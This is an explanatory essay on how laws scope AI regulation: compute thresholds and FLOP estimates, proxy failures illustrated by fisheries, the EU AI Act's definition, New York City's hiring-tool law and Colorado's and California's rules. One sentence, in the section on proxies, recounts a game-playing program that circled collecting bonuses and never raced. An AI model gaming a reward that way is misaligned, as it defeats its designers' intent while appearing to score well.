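# Regulating Chips, Computing Power, Electricity and Data Instead of Defining AI

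## Why laws struggle to define AI, and what an input rule is

A law that regulates artificial intelligence (AI) has to say what it covers. A definitional statute defines AI, or automated decision-making, and attaches duties to whatever fits the definition. An input rule attaches duties to something that goes into an AI system and that an official can measure, such as the speed of a chip, the number of calculations in a training run (the long computation that produces a model), the electrical load of a building or the amount of data a company holds. For example, the United States restricts exports of chips above a certain speed, and several American state laws single out models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations.

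An input rule spares legislators much of the work of defining AI. Its drawback is that inputs such as calculations or megawatts are only a proxy for what legislators usually care about, which is what a system can do and whom it might hurt.

### The scope clause and the word "AI"

A law's scope clause determines whether the law applies. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Jonas Schuett (2019) explains that the clause sets what the law regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and from when. His argument concerns the "what", which lawyers call the material scope. "This regulation applies to AI" is a scope clause, and "AI means..." is the definition it depends on. Schuett argues that the clause should not use the term "AI" if nobody can define it well.

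"AI" is hard to define in law partly because the term is so broad. People use it for programs that play games, write text, fake videos, predict the shapes of proteins and diagnose eye diseases, and these carry very different risks. What people call AI also changes over time. John McCarthy, who introduced the term in the 1950s, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more".

American federal law defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. *Regulating "AI" Is Confusing*, an essay by a former regulatory lawyer, points out that Microsoft Word's autocorrect fitted this definition nearly twenty years ago, since it makes recommendations. The definition therefore covers software that Congress presumably did not want to regulate.

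In 2011, Nevada passed the country's first statute on driverless cars. It covered vehicles that used "artificial intelligence" to drive themselves, and defined that term as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), commentators soon noticed that the statute also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, because a computer in those cars briefly takes over from the driver. The legislature had intended its onerous requirements only for fully autonomous vehicles, so it repealed the law and passed another with a more detailed definition.

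### Schuett's six requirements

Schuett derives six requirements for a legal definition from EU and American law and from good legislative practice. The definition must not be over-inclusive, covering cases the law has no reason to cover given its objective, or under-inclusive, missing cases the law has reason to cover. It must be precise enough that one can determine clearly whether a given case falls under it, and understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge. It should be practicable, so that people can apply it with little effort and with information they typically have. It should also be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

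Some of these requirements have constitutional weight. An over-inclusive definition violates the EU's principle of proportionality. An imprecise one violates the EU's principle of legal certainty and, in the United States, the vagueness doctrine, under which a statute fails if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". Practicability and flexibility are matters of good drafting.

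Schuett then tests existing definitions of AI, by computer scientists, legal scholars and governments, against this list of requirements. The definitions are over-inclusive because they cover systems that need no regulation, such as a chess program, which achieves goals in the world. Some are also under-inclusive. A definition based on achieving goals leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians, though regulators would surely want to cover it. The definitions are imprecise as well, because they explain AI by comparison with human intelligence, which is itself in dispute, or replace "intelligence" with an equally difficult word such as "goal". He calls it debatable whether they are understandable and practicable. They clearly meet only the requirement of flexibility, since some are decades old and still apply.

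Schuett answers the objection that courts already manage with many vague words by arguing that vagueness comes in degrees and that "AI" is an extremely vague term. He adds that leaving the matter to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. This seems right, though it doesn't show that legislators would solve it better. He concedes that scholars from common-law countries are more comfortable with definitions that courts develop, and that his own assessments are subjective.

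His proposal is to define the sources of risk instead. He sorts them into technical approaches (how someone made the system, for example by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards), applications (what people use it for, for example facial recognition) and capabilities (what it can do, for example physically handle objects). His scores are these:

| Requirement | Definitions of AI | Technical approaches | Applications | Capabilities |
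|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Fail | Fail | Meet | Fail |
| Not under-inclusive | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Precise | Fail | Meet | Meet | Meet |
| Understandable | Debatable | Meet | Meet | Meet |
| Practicable | Debatable | Meet | Meet | Meet |
| Flexible | Meet | Unknown | Debatable | Meet |

Schuett recommends combining elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that police use and that developers built using supervised learning (training on labelled examples). He argues that a combination targets risks more finely, which reduces over-inclusion and increases precision. It does not fix under-inclusion, a test that every option he scores fails, because each added condition narrows the rule. He does not score inputs, which most resemble his technical approaches. A count of calculations is about as precise as a legal criterion can be, but it is likely to be weak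 on flexibility, the one test that definitions of AI pass.

### What goes into an AI system

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data is the raw material, algorithms are the procedures for processing it, and compute carries out those procedures. Skilled people produce and combine all three. Compute comes from chips, which need electricity, so a government can regulate the same training run through an export licence, a developer's records or a connection to the grid.

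Their central claim is that compute is much easier to govern than the other inputs. Compute is detectable because a large AI cluster consists of tens of thousands of specialised chips in a building that may cover several football fields. They estimate that a machine with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling. A supplier can also withhold compute, because anyone who wants to use a chip must own or rent it, whoever possesses the chip can cut others off, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. Compute can be counted, since chips have published specifications. Governing it is also easier because a single manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced chips.

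An algorithm has none of these properties. Once it is published, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Most data is just as hard to control once published, although a company can keep its own data private. Talent is even harder to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control it.

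Regulating compute makes sense only if compute strongly affects what AI systems can do. To show that it does, Sastry and colleagues rely on scaling laws, the measured pattern that a model's errors on its training task fall smoothly and predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). The compute used to train notable systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023, which suggests that developers trusted this pattern enough to spend money on it. But scaling laws are less reliable for predicting particular skills, which regulators tend to worry about, than for predicting performance on the training task. Sastry and colleagues also warn that a specialised model may be dangerous even with little compute, that finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner runs there, and that training spread over many sites would be harder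 to see.

### Counting operations

Most of these rules measure computing in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures the amount of computing, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures its speed. The two are easy to confuse, partly because people write "FLOPs" for both.

Laws use speed in rules about chips, because a chip at customs has not computed anything yet. Rules about models use training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Multiplying speed by time gives the total number of operations. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), for instance, reports training compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second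 for a full day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

For language models there is a standard shortcut:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces into which developers cut text, about four characters each in English. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) gives the usual derivation of the factor of 6. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about 2 operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, another 4 per parameter, for a total of 6.

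Take the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family, which has 405 billion parameters and which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That figure agrees with the training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and equals about 440,000 petaflop-days. If each chip in a cluster sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 16,000 chips would finish the job in about ten weeks and 1,000 chips in about three years. Both runs use the same total compute, so a compute threshold treats them alike, while a rule about cluster speed would treat them differently.

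The shortcut is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) reports that the multiplier typically falls between 5 and 8, which gives a range of 3.2 to 5.1 × 10^25 operations for the Llama model. That range matters only to a developer close to a legal threshold. Newer designs raise larger questions. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, and the convention is to count only those. *ÜberWeb* (2026) does so for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and gets 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 400 billion would give a figure about 31 times as large.

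Reinforcement learning complicates this further because the model has to generate the trial answers it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one pass through the model to write the answers and another to check them against a reference model, on top of the usual training computation. By the same arithmetic, the total is roughly 10 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. Anyone drafting a rule has to decide whether the extra passes count as training.

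Still, these are disputes about arithmetic, and a developer can usually settle them itself. The owner of a Nevada car with collision avoidance could not have worked out their legal position so easily. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, gives an example. The developer followed the European Commission's guidelines and multiplied the number of chips by the hours they ran, their speed and the share of that speed used. For the larger model this came to about 4.6 × 10^23 operations. Even if every chip had run at full speed the whole time, the figure would have been 7.1 × 10^23, far below the threshold of 10^25 at which the EU's strictest duties for such models begin.

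### Proxies and how they fail

A proxy is something easy to measure that a law uses in place of what lawmakers care about. Proxies are common in law, often for good reason. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, LawAI borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who compares the rules "Speed Limit 55" and "drive safely". The speed limit describes safe driving less accurately, since some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. But it is the better rule because drivers can follow it and police can enforce it consistently.

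LawAI calls it governance misspecification when a proxy stops serving its purpose. The term comes from AI research, where engineers have long had trouble with proxy goals. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to win races, but the program drove in circles collecting bonuses instead.

Legal definitions can fail just as completely. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which let people copy music at home and in return added a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. Congress expected digital audio tape to become the household standard and wrote detailed definitions around it. Those definitions excluded recordings stored on an object that also holds computer programs, such as a hard drive. Less than six years later, the Rio was released, an early MP3 player that copied its music from a hard drive. The record industry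 sued, and a federal appeals court held that the Act did not apply. The judges acknowledged that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could now avoid the royalty by passing the music through a computer first.

Some critics think operations are a hopeless proxy. The essayist who raised the case of autocorrect compares compute thresholds to fighting wire fraud by measuring the kilowatt-hours an office building uses, and would have governments regulate fraud, weapons or medical products directly. The comparison goes too far, because training compute has some measured relation to what a model can do, while an office's electricity use doesn't indicate fraud. The essay's stronger point is that nobody has shown why the threshold should be set at one power of ten rather than another.

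### When a rule limits one input

A proxy may also fail because people respond to it. Economists point out that producers can usually make the same thing from different mixtures of inputs, so if a government taxes or limits one input, producers use more of the others. Fisheries are the best-documented case, because governments have spent decades limiting boats, engines and days at sea to protect fish.

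In the Alaskan halibut fishery, managers held down the catch by shortening the season but left entry open. *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries* (Kotlarov, 2018) reports that the season shrank from about 125 days in 1975 to about 25 in 1980, and that by the late 1980s thousands of vessels were racing one another in an opening of two or three days. The fleet landed 74 million pounds in 1988, up from 22 million in 1977. A recovering fish stock accounts for part of that increase, and newcomers for much of the growth in the fleet, so this is not a pure case of substitution. But it does show that limiting days may do little to limit fishing when boats and gear can increase freely.

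The evidence is cleaner from northern Australia, where the regulator restricted the size of prawn boats and their engines. *Technical efficiency effects of input controls* (Kompas, Nhu Che and Grafton, 2003) uses records from individual vessels to show that between 1990 and 2000 fishers shifted towards an unrestricted input, the length of the rope along the mouth of the net. The restrictions also made the fleet less efficient as they tightened. In British Columbia, according to Reimer in *Multiple Margins of Fishing Behavior*, the government limited the number of salmon boats in 1969 and then ended up limiting their tonnage, length and gear, as well as the combining of licences.

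The obvious remedy is to regulate the output, as Alaska did in 1995 when it gave each participant a share of the permitted catch. Squires, Maunder and colleagues (2016), in *Effort rights-based management*, agree that catch limits create better incentives, but find the choice much less clear after including the cost of estimating fish stocks and policing catches. The Faroe Islands switched from catch quotas to fishing days, partly because officials had struggled to forecast the right quota.

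Legislators face a similar choice with AI. A rule about what a model can do is like a catch limit, and its appeal depends on how well anyone can measure those abilities. A limit on training compute is like a limit on fishing days. Developers can still improve their algorithms and data, spend more inference compute (the operations a finished model uses to produce answers), or use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one to gain much of its ability with less training compute. They will presumably do more of this when the rule is more burdensome. Few companies would redesign a model to avoid filing a report, but more might do so to avoid a ban.

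### Three questions for an input rule

The first of three questions to ask about any input rule is whether people can escape it through a loophole, a lawful way to keep the regulated capability while staying outside the rule's wording. LawAI's example is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which barred nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circuit, so legally they were never in orbit.

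An input rule can also be over-inclusive, meaning that it applies to more than it was meant to. Most data centres run other work as well as AI, so a rule about their electricity affects banks and video services unless the drafter finds a way to exclude them.

The last question is durability, or how long the rule keeps covering the cases it was written for as technology changes. LawAI reports that the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. When costs fall this quickly, more capable models appear below a fixed threshold and unremarkable ones rise above it. Governments can revise the threshold, but *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that replacing each outdated measure is not enough, and that oversight bodies need a way to notice when their measures are losing accuracy.

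Input rules still need some definitions. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, set a threshold in operations and dollars, but applied it to "an artificial intelligence model". The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models add more verbal criteria to their numerical threshold. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and uses a figure of 10^23 operations only as an indication. The model must also be able to generate certain kinds of output, such as text or speech. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that a model above the figure is still excluded if it only transcribes speech or forecasts the weather, because it lacks general capabilities. Somebody still has to decide how many tasks a model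 must perform, and how well, before its capabilities count as general.

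## Laws that define AI: the EU AI Act and American decision-tool laws

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the best-known law that defines AI. Article 3(1) defines an "AI system", and the Act's rules on AI systems don't apply to software outside that definition, whatever people use it for. American states and cities have tended to use narrower definitions, which cover tools that make or assist decisions about people, such as whom to hire. New York City has been trying to apply such a definition the longest. Colorado rewrote its definition in 2026, before the first version had taken effect.

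### Article 3(1), element by element

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the AI Act's definition into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but companies and national regulators will presumably start from them.

| Element | Wording in Article 3(1) | The Commission's reading |
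|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | "a machine-based system" | Any computing hardware and software, including quantum computers and even biological systems that compute |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human control |
| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Learning while in use, which is optional because of the word "may" |
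| Objectives | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that a developer wrote into the system, or that one can deduce from its behaviour |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | The developer built the system with machine learning, or with logic applied to encoded knowledge |
| Outputs | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad categories, from estimates to fully automated choices |
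| Influence | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | An effect on objects, data or other software |

Most of these elements exclude very little. A system has autonomy even if a person must type in every input, as long as it generates the output by itself. Adaptiveness excludes nothing. A payroll program runs on a machine, calculates each salary by itself, has an objective and changes what arrives in people's bank accounts. It falls outside the definition because it lacks inference, which the Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition".

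Engineers use "inference" for what a finished model does when it produces an answer. The European Commission instead reads the Act's phrase "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase, when the system derives its way of working from data or encoded knowledge. Whether software counts as AI therefore depends largely on how it was built. The Commission relies on recital 12, a paragraph in the Act's preamble that helps courts interpret the text. The recital names two families of techniques, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which software reasons from facts and rules supplied by human experts. It also excludes systems that merely execute rules "defined solely by natural persons".

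### From a list of techniques to a verb

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 made this dependence explicit. It defined an AI system as software developed with one or more techniques listed in an annex, which the Commission could update. The annex had three entries: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. It is easy to check software against such a list, but the third entry covered much of ordinary statistics.

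Legislators dropped the annex during the negotiations and adopted wording close to that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The annex's first two entries survive in recital 12. The final Act does not list the third, although the Commission's guidelines restore "search and optimisation methods" as examples of logic-based approaches.

The list of outputs changed too. In *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, O'Shaughnessy (2022) pointed out that the OECD's earlier definition, adopted in 2019, mentioned only predictions, recommendations and decisions. It arguably left out systems that generate images or text, which the EU draft covered by adding "content". Within about three years, a respected body's definition had a serious gap.

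Critics thought the final wording was still far too broad. Barczentewicz and Stout (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier, Part I*, wrote that "varying levels of autonomy" could include very low levels, and that inferring from input how to generate content could describe nearly all software. They worried that the definition could cover expert systems, search algorithms and decision trees, which programmers have used for decades. They also doubted the exemption for rules that people write. Programmers already use AI assistants to generate code, so one could argue that the rules in an ordinary program no longer come "solely" from natural persons. This argument gets stronger as AI writes more code, and the Commission's guidelines do not address it.

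Barczentewicz and Stout would rather rely on existing laws against particular harms, such as copyright law. Failing that, they suggest limiting the Act to specific techniques that people now broadly consider AI. That would bring back the method of the 2021 draft with a shorter list, which somebody would have to keep current.

### What the Commission excludes

The European Commission approved a draft of its guidelines on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and formally adopted them that July. The guidelines exclude four groups of systems. The first covers systems that improve mathematical optimisation, such as a machine learning model that speeds up part of a weather simulation. The second is basic data processing, which includes databases, sales dashboards and standard spreadsheets without AI features. The third is classical heuristics, meaning rules of thumb that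 a programmer writes down. The Commission's example is a chess program that searches through possible moves. (Schuett had used a chess program to show that definitions of AI are over-inclusive.) The fourth is simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.

These exclusions answer much of the criticism, but the reasons for them are not very consistent. The weather model learns from data, but the European Commission excludes it because the learning improves computational performance and doesn't adjust the system's decision-making "in an intelligent way". Article 3(1) doesn't mention a method's age or a system's performance, yet the Commission relies on both elsewhere. It treats many years of use as a sign that a method is only basic data processing, and it excludes simple prediction systems "due to [their] performance" while conceding that they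 may technically rely on machine learning.

Expert systems cause similar trouble. The Commission gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but sixteen paragraphs later it refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". It also says that an exhaustive list of systems inside or outside the definition is impossible. That is honest, but it gives the owner of an unusual system little guidance.

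### A spreadsheet, a regression and a language model

Suppose a manager shortlists job applicants with a spreadsheet formula that gives two points for each year of experience and five for a degree, and rejects anyone with fewer than fifteen points. The formula has some autonomy, an objective and an output that affects people. The only requirement it doesn't meet is inference, because a person wrote the rule, so it is not an AI system.

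The employer might instead use logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as years of experience, and each b is a weight. A computer finds the weights that best fit the firm's records of whom it hired. This matches the Commission's description of supervised learning, and the Commission counts fraud detectors trained on labelled transactions as AI. Yet the guidelines name "linear or logistic regression methods" in the passage on excluded systems. That sentence may exclude regressions themselves, or only systems that speed them up. In the next sentence, the Commission concedes that "those models" can infer but says they do not go beyond basic data processing, which favours the first reading.

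If the second reading is right, the employer could copy the regression's weights into a spreadsheet and the result would still be AI, because a computer derived the weights from data. But it would look just like a formula the manager had written, so an inspector could not tell from the spreadsheet alone that it was AI.

A tool that uses a language model to rank applicants is clearly an AI system. The Commission cites models that learn to predict the next token as an example of self-supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, and mentions GPT technology as a way of generating content. The underlying model also falls under separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which use thresholds of training compute.

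The definition therefore works at both ends of the range but is hardest to apply to statistical scoring, which banks and employers used long before chatbots became a concern.

### Why the breadth matters less than it seems

Meeting the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system brings almost no duties by itself. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, and requires transparency for a limited number of others. High-risk status depends mostly on what a system is used for, and the listed uses include recruitment, education and credit. The European Commission says the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act.

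A company can therefore often avoid deciding whether its software counts as AI. If the software forecasts demand for umbrellas, the company need not work out whether the forecasting method "infers", because its legal duties would be the same either way. Most developers should only need to check the list of uses, although Barczentewicz and Stout feared that developers of traditional software would have to analyse their products in detail to see whether they were covered.

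When a use is on the high-risk list, whether the duties apply also depends on the definition of AI. Recruitment is on the list, but the manager's spreadsheet is not covered because it is not AI, and the regression may not be either. The risk here is that the definition is too narrow, since a firm that can present its tool as simple avoids every duty for high-risk systems. American legislators have met the same problem in laws that cover decision tools directly.

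### New York City's task force

In August 2017 James Vacca, a New York City councillor, introduced a bill to make city agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) recounts that city officials called the bill hard to implement and warned that people would "game" the systems. The council removed the disclosure requirement and voted 47 to 0 to create a task force instead, which had eighteen months to recommend how the city should oversee its "automated decision systems". Richardson worked at the AI Now Institute, which campaigned for stronger oversight, so her account comes from one side of the dispute, but it is detailed and gives dates.

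The task force first met in the summer of 2018 and made the definition an early priority. That August a coalition of outside experts proposed one that covered any software, system or process that "aims to aid or replace human decision making" (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, 2019). Members spent the autumn and winter mainly debating the definition. In April 2019 the chairs told the council that the group still had no agreement and had not examined any system the city used. O'Shaughnessy reports that a city agency objected at one hearing that the definition might include spreadsheet formulas. In May the task force published a checklist for deciding what counted, and its members publicly disagreed about it.

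In its final report, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) resorted to the wording of the law that created it, which covered computerised algorithms "used to make or assist in making decisions". It noted that many city employees use Microsoft Excel every day and that people may consider some such tools automated decision systems. The word "decision" was also a problem, because agencies make countless decisions, often in sequences, and it is not always clear where one begins. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* quotes the task force's complaint about the "absence of a shared language".

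The definition was only part of the problem. Members from outside government repeatedly asked for examples of the systems that agencies were using, but the chairs said the city did not plan to produce a list. People who cannot see any of the systems will struggle to agree on which ones a definition should cover. Richardson records complaints about both the definition and the lack of examples over the same months. The city now publishes an annual report on its algorithmic tools, and the March 2026 edition documented a record number. But each agency still has to judge which of its tools count, and City & State (2026) reports that a state audit in August 2026 criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools.

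### Local Law 144 and the employers who said nothing

The city's next attempt, Local Law 144, covers only automated tools used in hiring and promotion. The council passed it in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and gender bias, and must publish the results and notify applicants.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then defined those words narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence, including a human's judgement.

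Two employers could rent the same scoring tool, with one giving the score and the interview equal weight in its decision and the other giving the score 51 per cent. Only the second has to commission an audit, although a biased score would do nearly as much damage at the first. Applicants cannot see the weights. Often there may be no exact weights, since a recruiter who glances at a score and then reads a CV may not know which mattered more.

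*Null Compliance* (2024) examines what employers did under this law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, chosen at random from a list made up mainly of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates. They spent up to thirty minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a determined job seeker might. The researchers checked the students' findings, and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

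The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The sample leans towards professional jobs. The students also did not apply for the jobs, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants. Even so, the numbers are very low for a city where, according to surveys, such tools are common.

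Employers that published no audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use a tool, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have paid for an audit and kept it private. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer's silence is lawful because they do not know whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

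Employers also had a reason to want to fall outside the law. An audit reports impact ratios, each of which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. American lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, and publishing one could invite a lawsuit. By contrast, the maximum penalty for ignoring Local Law 144 is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. *Null Compliance* cites interviews in which auditors said that some clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish them. This evidence is consistent with employers publishing mainly favourable results, but does not prove that they did.

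More audits appeared later, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) drew on 116 that were public by early November 2024. But the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that it was "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the city's department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's newsletter (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

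The audit complicates the case against the definition. Trained auditors found seventeen problems where the city found one, so better enforcement would have helped even with the existing wording. Still, it is much harder for an enforcer to reconstruct how much weight a recruiter gave a score than to establish whether there was a score. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, regardless of how the system was built or how the employer says it uses the result.

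### Colorado drops the word "AI"

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, from May 2024, defined AI systems in general and then classed some as "high-risk" by their use. Its general definition came almost word for word from the international one that the EU also uses. A system was "high-risk" if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision about someone's job, home, loan or similar opportunity. Developers and users of such systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination".

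The law never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court suspended enforcement on 27 April. A replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, was introduced and signed into law in the first two weeks of May. According to CFO Dive, xAI objected in particular to the term "algorithmic discrimination", which it called unconstitutionally vague. The definition of AI was therefore not the main target, and a law with an acceptable definition of its scope can still be challenged over the wording of its duties.

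Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), regulates "automated decision-making technology". The term means technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output, such as a score or a recommendation, that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. As the National Law Review notes, the statute avoids the term "artificial intelligence". The basic definition covers software that follows rules written by a person as well as software that learned from data.

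That definition is very wide, but the rest of the law narrows it. Duties apply only when the technology "materially influences" a decision in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. The output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law also excludes some tools, including calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning. General chatbots are also excluded if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use.

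Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the new test may cover more tools than "substantial factor" did, and Lowenstein Sandler also thinks it broadens the law. However, ZwillGen points out that the law no longer covers legal services. The duties also became lighter. Companies must tell people that they use such a tool, explain its role within thirty days of an unfavourable decision, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. This exchange seems sensible, because a wide definition does less harm when the companies it covers by mistake have only light duties.

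The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cautions that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. There is no evidence yet of how companies will apply it. They will still decide for themselves whether a score was more than a trivial factor, so null compliance could return. However, it is harder to call a ranking trivial than to say it was not the heaviest factor.

### California narrows its rules

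California, by contrast, narrowed its definition. In November 2024, its privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, proposed rules on technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it. The last phrase would have covered a tool whose score was a key factor in a person's decision. The agency removed that phrase after businesses objected. The final rules, adopted in 2025, cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

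The agency did try to stop companies from avoiding the rules by having an employee click "approve". Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies that were already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to meet the duties on automated decisions.

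The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* groups Colorado's statute and California's rules together because both depend on how people use a system, not how they build it. That grouping is right, but one use-based definition can still cover a system that another excludes. The table applies all four laws to versions of the hiring tools described above.

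| Hiring tool | EU definition | Local Law 144 | Colorado (2026) | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written spreadsheet formula that rejects applicants automatically | No | Probably not | Probably yes | Yes |
| Regression score, one of several equal factors that a recruiter weighs | Disputed | No | Yes, if it affects the outcome | No, if the review is genuine |
| Language model's ranking, which counts for more than anything else a recruiter considers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if the review is genuine |

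The EU definition clearly leaves out only one of the tools, the crude spreadsheet, which both American states would probably regulate. In California, even a powerful language model is outside the rules as long as a competent person really checks its work. That may be a reasonable policy, since the agency wants to encourage human review, but it makes the scope of the rules depend on whether a recruiter actually thinks through the model's output.

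### Broad, narrow or by use

O'Shaughnessy defends broad definitions. The best evidence for his view is a very simple algorithm that British regulators used in 2020, after the pandemic had closed schools, to work out pupils' exam grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. It used decades-old statistical methods. Students and parents protested that it was opaque and unreliable, and senior civil servants resigned. O'Shaughnessy argues that people easily overlook the harm simple algorithms do because the mathematics looks objective. He would start with a broad scope and narrow it only where enforcement requires it or where only complex systems cause the harm.

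The grading algorithm is also a good test of the Commission's guidelines. Education is a high-risk area under the EU Act, but a company could defend such a system today by pointing out that its methods are old and statistical, which the Commission treats as signs that software is not AI. A definition that excludes familiar techniques to avoid regulating harmless software will also exclude some harmful software, because the harm here came from how the algorithm was used, not from its technique.

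The usual objection to a broad definition is the burden it creates. New York's task force shows that this burden can be real, since a dispute over spreadsheets helped use up much of its term. But the task force had little besides the definition to limit its scope. The EU and Colorado combine a broad definition with a list of uses, which excludes most harmless software without requiring anyone to settle what intelligence is. O'Shaughnessy favours this approach, provided governments can easily update the list.

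The evidence against narrow definitions is stronger, though it comes mostly from one city and poor enforcement explains part of it. Local Law 144 made coverage depend on a fact that only the employer knew and that the employer could change, and most employers who replied to the researchers said they were not covered. California's test of human involvement has the same weakness, but its criteria for genuine review are stricter.

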